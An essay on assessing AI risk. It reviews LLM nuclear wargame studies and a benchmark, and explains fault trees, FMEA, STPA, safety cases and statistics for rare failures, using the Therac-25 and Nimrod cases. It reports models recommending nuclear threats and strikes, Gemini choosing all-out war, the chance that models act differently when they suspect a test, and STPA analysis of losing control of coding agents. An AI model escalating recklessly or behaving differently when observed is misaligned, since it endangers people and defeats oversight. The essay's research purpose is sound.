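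Payne's best reply is that the rules cannot explain everything, because the three models behaved very differently under the same rules. That is right, and the differences between models are probably more informative than the high overall rate of nuclear use. But the games don't show that any of these models would recommend a strike if it had to take the deaths into account.

### A benchmark with a different answer

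*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) asked eight models for advice in single questions, with no opponent and no score. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country and some of the wording. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

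Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

These results look very different from Payne's 95%, but that figure counts games, and the benchmark counts answers. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each on average, counting both players. If every decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be

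1 − 0.98³¹ = 47%.

Payne's count also includes the gravest threats. The least escalatory model in the benchmark chose a nuclear threat or strike 8% of the time, and at that rate 92% of games would contain at least one such choice. This estimate is rough because decisions within a game affect one another and the benchmark's figure includes milder threats. Still, the two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers, and in both, models threatened nuclear attack much more often than they chose all-out war.

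The two studies are harder to reconcile on GPT-5.2, which both tested. In the benchmark, its rate of nuclear threats and strikes rose by only 4.2 percentage points when sentences were added about a threat to the country's survival and a strategic nuclear strike. Its behaviour changed much more in Payne's games. Time pressure could explain the difference, because the sentences added in the benchmark set no deadline, but so could an aggressive opponent or a score that showed the model was losing.

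The benchmark also showed that models often changed their answers when asked the same question again, which a single run would not reveal. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues sensibly do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

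### Fifty words of instructions

Several studies have found that wording can change a model's choices. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found this in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In a more direct example from Payne's transcripts, Claude justified pressing its attack by quoting the scenario's statement that "this opportunity may not come again".

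The same sensitivity can make a model more restrained. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera's calm scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. They first cut its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, from 1 to 0.01, and the average escalation score fell by 48%. In a separate test at the original temperature, they told the model to think about de-escalation before acting, which reduced the score by 57%. Nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none.

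Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested only one small model, which is too little to support that conclusion, and they did not measure whether the nations achieved their other goals. An adviser that always urges restraint may serve its country badly, as GPT-5.2's losses in the games without deadlines suggest. A model's escalation score also depends on its instructions. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve the score, a careless instruction of the same length could presumably raise it.

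### Experts in the same game

Payne's tournament and the benchmark didn't include people, so they can't show whether models are more warlike than the officials they would advise. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with older models. They put 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, through a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams advised the president, first on how to respond to a stand-off at sea and then on what to do after an AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The game had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams facing the same choices.

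GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were not closer to human behaviour. The experts were often aggressive too. Expert teams that acted aggressively in the first round did so again in the second 94% of the time. Even after a de-escalatory first round, 65% of expert teams turned aggressive, compared with 86% for GPT-4o.

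The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of some simulated teams as a "strict pacifist" and every member of others as an "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant difference in what the teams did. A planner who used these models to predict an unusual foreign leader would mostly learn how the models behave by default.

### Does the model think it is a game?

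A model might also behave differently if it thinks the crisis is fiction or a test. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. Payne called the leaders President Alpha and Premier Beta, which makes the fiction fairly obvious. A model may play to win if it recognises a game, or hold back if it suspects a safety test, so a simulation could overstate or understate how aggressively it would act in a real crisis.

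Lamparth and colleagues found that stressing that the players were only role-playing did not change the results for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. This is weak evidence about current models, and telling a model that the players are role-playing is different from the model suspecting a test. Researchers could present the same crisis once as an obvious game and once as a routine staff request with realistic documents, then compare the answers.

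### Advisers and players

As Payne says, nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of these decisions, according to Jensen and colleagues. Models are much more likely to act as advisers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft military plans with language models and test the plans in automated wargames.

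Rivera and colleagues warn that officials may come to follow such advice with little thought, which would be another case of automation bias. None of these experiments measured how often people would accept a model's recommendation to threaten nuclear war.

The simulations also did not test the task that Petrov and the NORAD staff faced, which was to decide whether a warning was true. Payne's first-strike scenario comes closest, because it tells each player that the enemy may be about to launch. In one game, Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn, and its stated reason was that its chance to strike first was disappearing. In another, Claude began by pulling back. Its stated reasons were that its intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to avoid. That resembles Petrov's caution, but the players had no second sensor to check.

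A better way to test a model as an adviser would be to give it the 1979 warning with the satellite and radar data, and ask whether the attack was real. The test would also need versions in which the attack was real, because otherwise a model that called every warning false would get a perfect score.

### Possible failures and their probability

Gemini's choice of all-out war shows that a model can make that choice under those conditions, but not that Gemini would make it in 7% of real crises. Payne picked scenarios that put the players under pressure, and nobody knows how often real crises would resemble them. The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health had the same limitation.

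For a particular kind of crisis, the chance of a disaster caused by a model's advice is roughly

chance of the crisis × chance of dangerous advice in it × chance that people follow the advice.

Games provide evidence only about the second factor, and only for the model, rules and instructions that the researchers used. Playing 10,000 games instead of 21 would give a more precise estimate of that factor but no estimate of the other two.

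Games are much better at finding faults to fix. A defence ministry could give its planning software the same crisis many times, in several wordings, with and without a deadline. If the advice jumped from waiting to threatening a nuclear strike, the ministry would have good reason to correct the software or restrict its use, even without knowing how likely the crisis was. Steady answers would be less informative, because GPT-5.2 also looked restrained until Payne gave it a deadline.

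## Hazard analysis before a system is used

Hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, can start while the system is still being designed and faults are easy to correct. A defence ministry, by contrast, can't test a model's advice in a simulated crisis until it has the model. Engineers have practised hazard analysis for decades. One of its best-documented failures involved the Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine that ran on software without AI.

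The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it used a beam about 100 times stronger to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter weakened before they reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose. Nancy Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995) describes how the Canadian manufacturer, AECL, replaced many of the usual hardware safeguards against this with software checks.

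AECL analysed the safety of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in March 1983. It assigned a probability of 1 in 100 billion to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 in a billion to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, quickly changed it to "e" for electrons, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. It often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the intended 180, and died five months later. This was one of six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

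### A fault tree without the software

AECL had used a fault tree, which starts from a disaster, such as an overdose, and works backwards. Analysts write down what could directly cause the disaster, then what could cause each of those things, until they reach events whose probability they can estimate, such as the failure of a resistor. They connect the causes with two kinds of gate:

- At an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough. If they are all rare, their probabilities roughly add up.
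- At an AND gate, all the causes must happen together. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software sets up the machine incorrectly once in 10,000 treatments, and that a separate switch meant to block the beam fails once in 100,000. An overdose requires both failures, so its probability is 1 in a billion. Without the switch, it is 1 in 10,000. AECL had removed safeguards of this kind. Its older Therac-20 had the same software error that caused the Tyler overdose, but hardware safeguards prevented injuries.

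AECL's fault tree did not show the danger because the analysts had left out programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them. They attributed computer errors only to faulty parts and random disturbances. They also assumed, correctly, that software does not wear out, but a programming error is present from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. In Tyler, the software missed a correction because the operator made it so quickly. She had become faster with practice, which increased the danger, but AECL's report gave a fixed probability.

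AECL also used its calculations as a reason to dismiss evidence. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, it blamed a switch, though its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machine and calculated that the change had made it 100,000 times safer. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a radiation burn, AECL cited the calculation and did not investigate. After the Tyler accident, an AECL engineer reportedly told the clinic that the machine could not overdose a patient. The clinic started using it again on 7 April, and four days later the machine fatally overdosed another patient.

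Leveson writes in *The Therac-25* (2017) that in 30 years of studying accidents involving software, she always found a probability calculation that had persuaded managers the accident could not occur. Her sample is biased, since investigators rarely study systems that have not failed. Independently of those cases, she also argues that engineers who knew enough about a particular software flaw to give it a probability could simply fix it. Testing can put an upper limit on a system's likely overall failure rate, but no realistic amount of testing could support a figure of 1 in 100 billion.

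Fault trees can still be useful when their probability estimates are poor. After the accidents, AECL did another analysis, which assigned every kind of software failure the same rate of one in 10,000 hours. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares this to using one failure rate for every possible fault in a car. The analysts could still see which single failures would be enough to harm a patient. A consultant who inspected the code was not highly confident in the parts that controlled the beam's energy and spread, so AECL protected both with safeguards that did not depend on the computer.

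### Scoring failures one at a time

Hospitals more often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works in the other direction, from a single failure to its consequences. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the steps:

1. Choose a risky process and bring together a team from different professions.
2. Draw the process as a flowchart.
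3. List the ways each step could fail, with the causes and effects.
4. Score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, for probability and for detectability, where a high score means that staff would probably not notice the failure in time. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
5. Recommend changes, usually starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

For a sepsis alarm, one failure might be that nobody records a patient's temperature. A team might score it 7 for severity, 8 for probability and 6 for detectability, which gives a risk priority number of 336.

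Shebl and her colleagues tested how well this works. In 2009, two teams at English teaching hospitals analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the teams' lists of possible failures with 22 incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. Thirteen were of types the teams had listed. The nine they had missed were seven omitted doses and two prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

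Both teams missed omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. Perhaps people who go through a process step by step think mainly about how each step could be done badly, and forget that a step might be skipped. All 22 incidents had occurred before the teams met, so somebody could have given them the reports. The sample is small and staff do not report every error, so the true share of failures that the teams foresaw could be higher or lower than 59%.

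A companion study compared the two teams' lists. Each team had found 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50, or 34%. If it also found 34% of all possible failures, the total is about 147. The teams found 83 different failures between them, so both missed about 64. This assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. But both teams probably found the obvious ones, which would make the true total higher. If they described the same failure in different words, the total would be lower. Either way, a hospital that held only one of these exercises would have had a very incomplete list.

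### Why the risk number misleads

The scores in an FMEA are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the scores treats them as if they measured amounts.

The probability scale in the antibiotics study shows the problem. A score of 5 meant a failure once every six months, 8 meant once a month, and 9 meant once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 makes a failure six times as frequent and raises its risk number by 60%, while going from 8 to 9 makes it about nine times as frequent but raises the number by only 12.5%.

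That can put failures in the wrong order. Compare two failures that are equally hard to detect, each scoring 5:

| | Severity | Probability | Detectability | Risk number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 6 | 9 | 5 | 270 |
| Failure B | 7 | 8 | 5 | 280 |

The team would deal with B first, although A happens about nine times as often and is only one step less severe. B might be worse if a severity score of 7 means permanent injury and a 6 means an extra day in hospital. The team cannot tell from the numbers, because nobody has decided how many extra days in hospital are as bad as one permanent injury.

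Small disagreements about scores also have uneven effects. In an example from Shebl and colleagues, a mild but frequent failure scores 3 × 8 × 8 and a severe but rare one scores 8 × 3 × 8, so both come to 192. Adding one point for severity raises the first to 256 but the second to only 216. A team could avoid most of this problem by discussing the severe failures first, whatever their total score, and then estimating how often each one happens, using ordinary units such as times per year.

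Time is the other difficulty. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka et al., 2026) describes the method's introduction at a Finnish children's hospital. Staff proposed 19 topics but completed only eight analyses, and dropped seven others for lack of time. The completed analyses took fairly little staff time, about 13 hours each, estimated by multiplying the size of each team by the length of its meetings. In total, staff found 59 possible failures and planned 52 corrections. But for a new electronic record system in intensive care, three people met for three hours in total and found seven possible failures, which seems very few for software that affects almost everything the unit does. The study did not measure whether the corrections made patients safer.

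### Who controls what, and how they know

Both methods look mainly for parts or steps that fail. But the order to make Patriot launchers ready, which led to Nathan White's death, was dangerous even though the launchers worked properly. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed in the early 2000s, is meant to find dangers of this kind. It treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps, as Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, explain:

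1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, such as a death, and which hazards could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm if conditions are bad enough.
2. Draw the control structure. This is a diagram of the people and machines that give instructions, what they control, and the feedback that tells them what is happening.
3. For each instruction, or control action, work out when it would be unsafe.
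4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about. These explanations are called loss scenarios.

Google engineers writing for USENIX, a computing association, say there are only four kinds of unsafe control action: failing to give a necessary instruction, giving a wrong one, giving one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping one too soon or continuing it for too long. An analyst who checks every action for all four has to consider omissions, which both antibiotics teams overlooked.

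The engineers illustrate the method with an outage at Google in 2021. A program there reduced the computing capacity reserved for services that were not using all of it. It received a figure for one important service that was much too low, and scheduled a large cut. The cut would not take effect for several weeks, so that somebody could stop it, but nobody had arranged for the program to notify anyone. The service failed when the cut took effect, although the program had done what its designers intended with the information it had.

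The engineers report that feedback is often less well understood than control. Minab is a tragic example, because the planners' instructions reached the missiles but the analyst's note about the school never reached the target database.

### A sepsis alarm, worked through

Suppose a hospital is about to switch on software that warns nurses about sepsis. The losses it wants to avoid are a patient's death after staff recognised sepsis too late, and harm to other patients because false alarms took up staff time. One hazard is that a patient has untreated sepsis and nobody who could treat it knows.

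The control structure has four levels. A hospital committee chooses the threshold for alerts and the rules for muting them. The software sends alerts to a nurse, the nurse calls a doctor, and the doctor orders treatment. Feedback goes the other way. Staff record temperatures, blood pressures and test results, and the software uses them to calculate a score.

The analysts then take each control action in turn. For the alert, the four kinds of unsafe action might look like this:

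| Alert | What happens on the ward | One possible cause | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | A patient has untreated sepsis and no alert sounds | Nobody has recorded vital signs for hours, so the score is out of date | Display "no current score" when the data are old |
| Needless | Staff leave one patient to check another who does not have sepsis | The hospital copied another hospital's threshold | Choose the threshold using the hospital's own patients |
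| Too late | The alert sounds after a doctor has ordered antibiotics | The order itself raises the score | Leave treatment orders out of the score |
| Silenced too soon | A nurse dismisses a false alert, and the patient develops sepsis while repeat alerts are muted | The mute lasts a fixed eight hours | End the mute if the score rises |

Each entry can have several causes, and the Google engineers suggest four places to look. For the missing alert, the software may calculate the score badly, or it may receive wrong or old data. It may send the alert to the phone of a nurse who has gone home. Or a nurse may receive the alert but be unable to reach a doctor, which leaves the patient no better off. Improving the model would fix only the first of these problems.

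In the case in the table's fourth row, a nurse who starts a shift halfway through an eight-hour mute could also take the silence to mean that the patient is well. Leveson found that some newer safety-critical systems let operators switch off an alarm without leaving any sign that it was off. The screen should therefore show which patients' alerts are muted and until when.

The diagram would also show that the committee gets no feedback on the threshold it chose. Nobody tells it how many patients developed sepsis without an alert or how often nurses dismiss alerts. It could fix this by asking for a monthly list of sepsis patients with the times of each patient's first alert and first treatment.

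This example is easier than a real analysis because researchers have already measured several of these faults in the Epic model. A team working in 2018 might have missed some of them. Even a perfect analysis would have shown only that alerts could be missing or late. The hospital would have needed a trial on its own patients to learn how often this happened.

### Does STPA find more?

People who have used STPA generally report that it found things they had not expected. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google concluded that doing the analysis at the design stage and fixing the defects it identified "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The company has since used the method on some of its most complex systems and reports finding hundreds of scenarios that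 could have led to trouble, with each analysis taking some weeks of an engineer's time.

This is encouraging, but Google was judging its own work, and it is easier to see that an analysis would have prevented an incident after the incident has happened. Google also does not report how many of these problems equally good engineers would have found in the same time with other methods. A fair test would give similar teams the same new system and the same number of hours, have some use STPA and others FMEA, and later compare the problems each team predicted with what went wrong.

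In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a prototype robot that holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for a breast X-ray. They combined STPA with a method that examines how information passes between parts of a system. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing or from someone misunderstanding what the robot was doing, rather than from a broken part. A list of component failures would probably miss such hazards, though the researchers did not make one for comparison.

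*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA and two related methods to examine, from public documents, how a leading AI company might lose control of the AI agents that write its own code. The documents name someone who can widen an AI system's use before an audit, but nobody with the matching authority to narrow it. A company may well have such a person without saying so publicly, but the gap is worth asking about. Hospitals are similarly advised to decide in advance who can take an AI device out of service.

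Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents would probably produce a different list of hazards, so STPA may share the weakness that the two antibiotics teams exposed in FMEA. Success on present systems also doesn't show that STPA would work on much more capable ones. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied STPA to an imagined intelligence agency whose AI agents monitor chat messages. They wrote that there could be no evidence yet about AI that matches or exceeds people in general ability.

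STPA is also hard to learn. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a three-day workshop filled within days, but only about half of those who registered came, and most attendees never tried the method on their own system. Google can afford to train more specialists, but a district hospital buying a sepsis alarm probably has nobody who has done an STPA.

Language models could reduce the work. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model that is now well out of date, to help analyse an app that recommends walking trails. It listed 1,159 possible hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, and with human supervision the researchers merged these into 50. One was that the app might send people to a trail in dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have thought of without a systematic search. That danger seems fairly obvious, so the example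 mostly shows how easily developers overlook hazards when they do not search for them. The researchers did not check whether the model had missed anything important. If many hospitals used the same model to find hazards, they could all miss the same ones, which would be another common-cause failure.

### From a list of hazards to a safety case

A list of hazards does not say whether a system is safe enough to use. For that, some industries require a safety case, which Mylius describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The argument divides one large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the sepsis alarm, the main claim might be that it is safe enough for adult wards at one particular hospital, and the supporting claims might be these:

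- It detects enough cases early enough to help. The evidence is a silent trial on the hospital's own patients.
- Nurses respond to the alerts. The evidence is a record of response times over several weeks, including nights.
- When it misses a case, staff still have a good chance of noticing. The evidence is that nurses' routine checks are as frequent as they were before.
- Somebody will notice if it gets worse. The evidence is a monthly comparison of alerts with diagnoses, and the name of the person who reads it.

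A reader can disagree with any line or see that it lacks evidence. An overall accuracy figure supports only part of the first claim.

England requires documents of this kind for much of its health software. The DCB0129 standard applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that uses the product. Each must keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case, and a suitably trained clinician must oversee the work. Having two cases makes sense because the manufacturer does not know what threshold a hospital will choose or how many nurses it has at night, and the hospital usually cannot find out how the manufacturer trained the model.

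Britain's Ministry of Defence has long required safety cases for its equipment. In November 2024 it added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, which calls for assurance throughout a system's life and for senior officers with specific responsibility for AI. Continuing assurance matters because AI software can change more often than an aircraft does. If a developer retrains a model that recognises vehicles, the old test results may no longer describe what it does, so the safety case needs new evidence.

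### The Nimrod that was "safe"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team and the research company QinetiQ had worked on between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review, reported in 2009 that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. The design had put fuel dangerously close to the pipe for decades, and careful work on the safety case should have revealed this. But the people responsible assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and writing the case had become a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still open and about another 30%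 were unclassified.

AECL had made much the same mistake. The Therac-25's software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and the company took this reliability as proof of safety. The Nimrod example raises a serious objection to safety cases in general, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A hospital that has already paid for a sepsis alarm, or an armed force in a hurry to use a new targeting system, has the same incentive. A long safety case can be more dangerous than having none if it persuades others to stop asking questions.

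Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. The advantage of even a bad safety case over none is that other people can check it. Anyone who had asked for the Nimrod's list of hazards could have seen how many were unresolved, but nobody with the power to stop the process read it critically enough.

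*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) quotes a proposal by J. A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute that a panel independent of the manufacturer should analyse each new type of radiation machine before anyone uses it. Rawlinson noted that few hospital physicists had the time or resources to do this alone. Hospitals buying AI today have the same problem, and a shared panel would spare hundreds of them from repeating the work, although each would still have to check its own thresholds and staffing.

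Stricter rules about evidence could also help. Leveson recommends the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which bases decisions only on observations, measurements and tests that somebody can verify. It does not accept predicted probabilities, so it would have rejected AECL's figure of 1 in 100 billion. The Navy set up the programme after the Thresher sank in 1963. Before then the Navy had lost about one submarine every three years, and in the following 54 years it lost none that the programme had certified. Better designs and training probably explain some of that improvement.

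An AI system would be harder to certify than a hull because its performance also depends on the patients or the enemy it meets, whereas an inspector can measure a weld and expect it to be the same next month. But a hospital could still require that the claims it can check be verified before they go into the safety case. For example, it would include "Nurses respond to alerts within ten minutes" only after somebody had timed them.

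## Estimating the risk of failures that have not been seen

A hospital can easily time how quickly nurses respond to alerts because they do it every day, but the failures it fears most may never have happened there. For those, it can count only the times when nothing went wrong. Statisticians can calculate how much reassurance a record without failures gives, and it is usually less than people expect.

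### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital has used a system *n* times without a failure. If each use has the same chance *p* of failing, and the uses are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make the record very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce it less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

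(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a system has not failed in n independent uses, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the system would fail about 1,000 times if hospitals used it a million times.

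*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. No patient in these series had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The highest risk consistent with this record was 4 in 1,000 for one series and 12 in 100 for another, so some surgeons had been much too quick to call the technique safe.

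The rule gives a worst case, and the true rate is probably much lower. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate. In their example, a hospital has two complications in 500 feeding-tube insertions, changes its procedure, and has none in the next 125. The old rate was 0.4% and their formula gives a new rate of 0.32%, which they interpret as an improvement. That interpretation is too generous, because even if the change had made no difference, the hospital would have had a 61% chance of seeing no complications in 125 insertions.

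*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out that a clean record also depends on how hard people looked for failures. If staff notice only one failure in five, the upper bound on the failure rate is five times as high, so 3,000 uses with no observed failures are consistent with a rate of up to 1 in 200.

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of language models. One widely used test, AdvBench, has 520 harmful prompts, so a model that refuses all of them could still comply with about 0.6% of such prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that 520 refusals raise the odds that a model misbehaves 0.5% of the time rather than 1% by a factor of about 14. They raise the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Such tests are therefore quite good evidence about common faults but nearly useless for very rare ones.

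### Why testing cannot prove extreme reliability

A common target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that engineers testing one such computer would have to wait, on average, ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, to see it fail once.

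| Copies under test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Flight computers were expensive, so engineers could rarely test more than ten. A language model is much cheaper to copy, and a popular chatbot answers more questions in a week than any laboratory could ask, but somebody has to check the answers. To show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice less than once in a million answers, doctors would have to check 3 million answers and find no dangerous advice. At two minutes each, that would take one doctor about 50 years of full-time work.

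Littlewood and Strigini put the problem another way. If testers start with no opinion about a program and it runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After the program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. Testers can justify more confidence if they have other evidence, such as a very simple design or long experience with a similar product. Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence would help, but not nearly enough to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours, let alone the figures that AECL assigned to the Therac-25.

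Fixing faults as they appear also helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

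Engineers have tried to get around this problem by asking several teams to write the same program and using the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult, so an input that makes one version fail will probably make others fail too.

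Testing may not reveal that two systems tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli give an example in which 100 years of testing would probably produce no joint failures, even though joint failures were over 300 times as likely as they would be if the systems failed independently. A hospital that uses one language model to check another should therefore not multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

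### The chance of something new

The rule of three applies to a kind of failure that somebody has already thought of. The two antibiotics teams in English hospitals gave a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure both had missed. The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates how often a new kind of failure will turn up.

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats this many times. What is the chance that the next ball has a new colour? The Good–Turing estimate is

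number of colours seen exactly once / number of draws.

If hospital staff have sorted 200 incident reports into kinds, and 18 of those kinds have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next report is of a new kind is about 18/200, or 9%.

This works because each report can be treated as if it were the latest to arrive. It would have been new to someone who had read only the other 199 if none of them was of the same kind. That is true of 18 of the 200 reports, or 9%. The next report should have about the same chance of being new, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

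The estimate can be inaccurate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) found that its average squared error is at most about 0.62/*n*, where *n* is the number of reports. With 200 reports, the typical error could be up to about 5.5 percentage points, which is large beside an estimate of 9%. The error can be larger still with smaller samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers fell into six groups, three of which had only one member, so the estimated chance of a new answer was 3/15, or 20%. The true figure was 21%, but the estimate was this close partly by luck. With one more or one fewer single-member group, it would have been 27% or 13%.

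The result also depends on how finely staff sort the reports. If they treat "wrong dose" as one category, there will be few single cases, but if they make a separate category for every drug, there may be dozens. The hospital should choose categories that need different remedies and then keep them fixed.

The estimate doesn't measure severity, so the next new kind of incident could be a misspelt name or a death. It also doesn't show how many unseen kinds make up the 9%. If there is only one, the hospital will probably meet it soon and can then fix it. If there are 900, each accounting for 0.01% of incidents, fixing one would barely change the total. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this problem for self-driving cars. If most unknown hazards are individually rare, a developer may not be able to afford to find enough of them before launch, even if it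 has fixed every hazard it knows about.

### Forecasting from the worst few queries

The methods so far use only whether a failure occurred. With a language model, testers can sometimes measure how close it came to failing. The same question can get a harmless answer today and a harmful one tomorrow. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a particular query produces an unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method, developed mainly at the AI company Anthropic, works like this:

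1. Collect perhaps 1,000 queries of the kind that people will send.
2. Measure the elicitation probability of each one. Most will be tiny.
3. Take the ten highest. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare such queries are.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use, and read off the highest probability likely to occur among them.

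The invented numbers below illustrate such a line. Each tenfold increase in queries reduces the size of the exponent by the same proportion, here a third.

| Number of queries | Exponent (power of ten) | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million | measured |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

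A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. The measured probabilities would still show that 100,000 queries are likely to include one that gets a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

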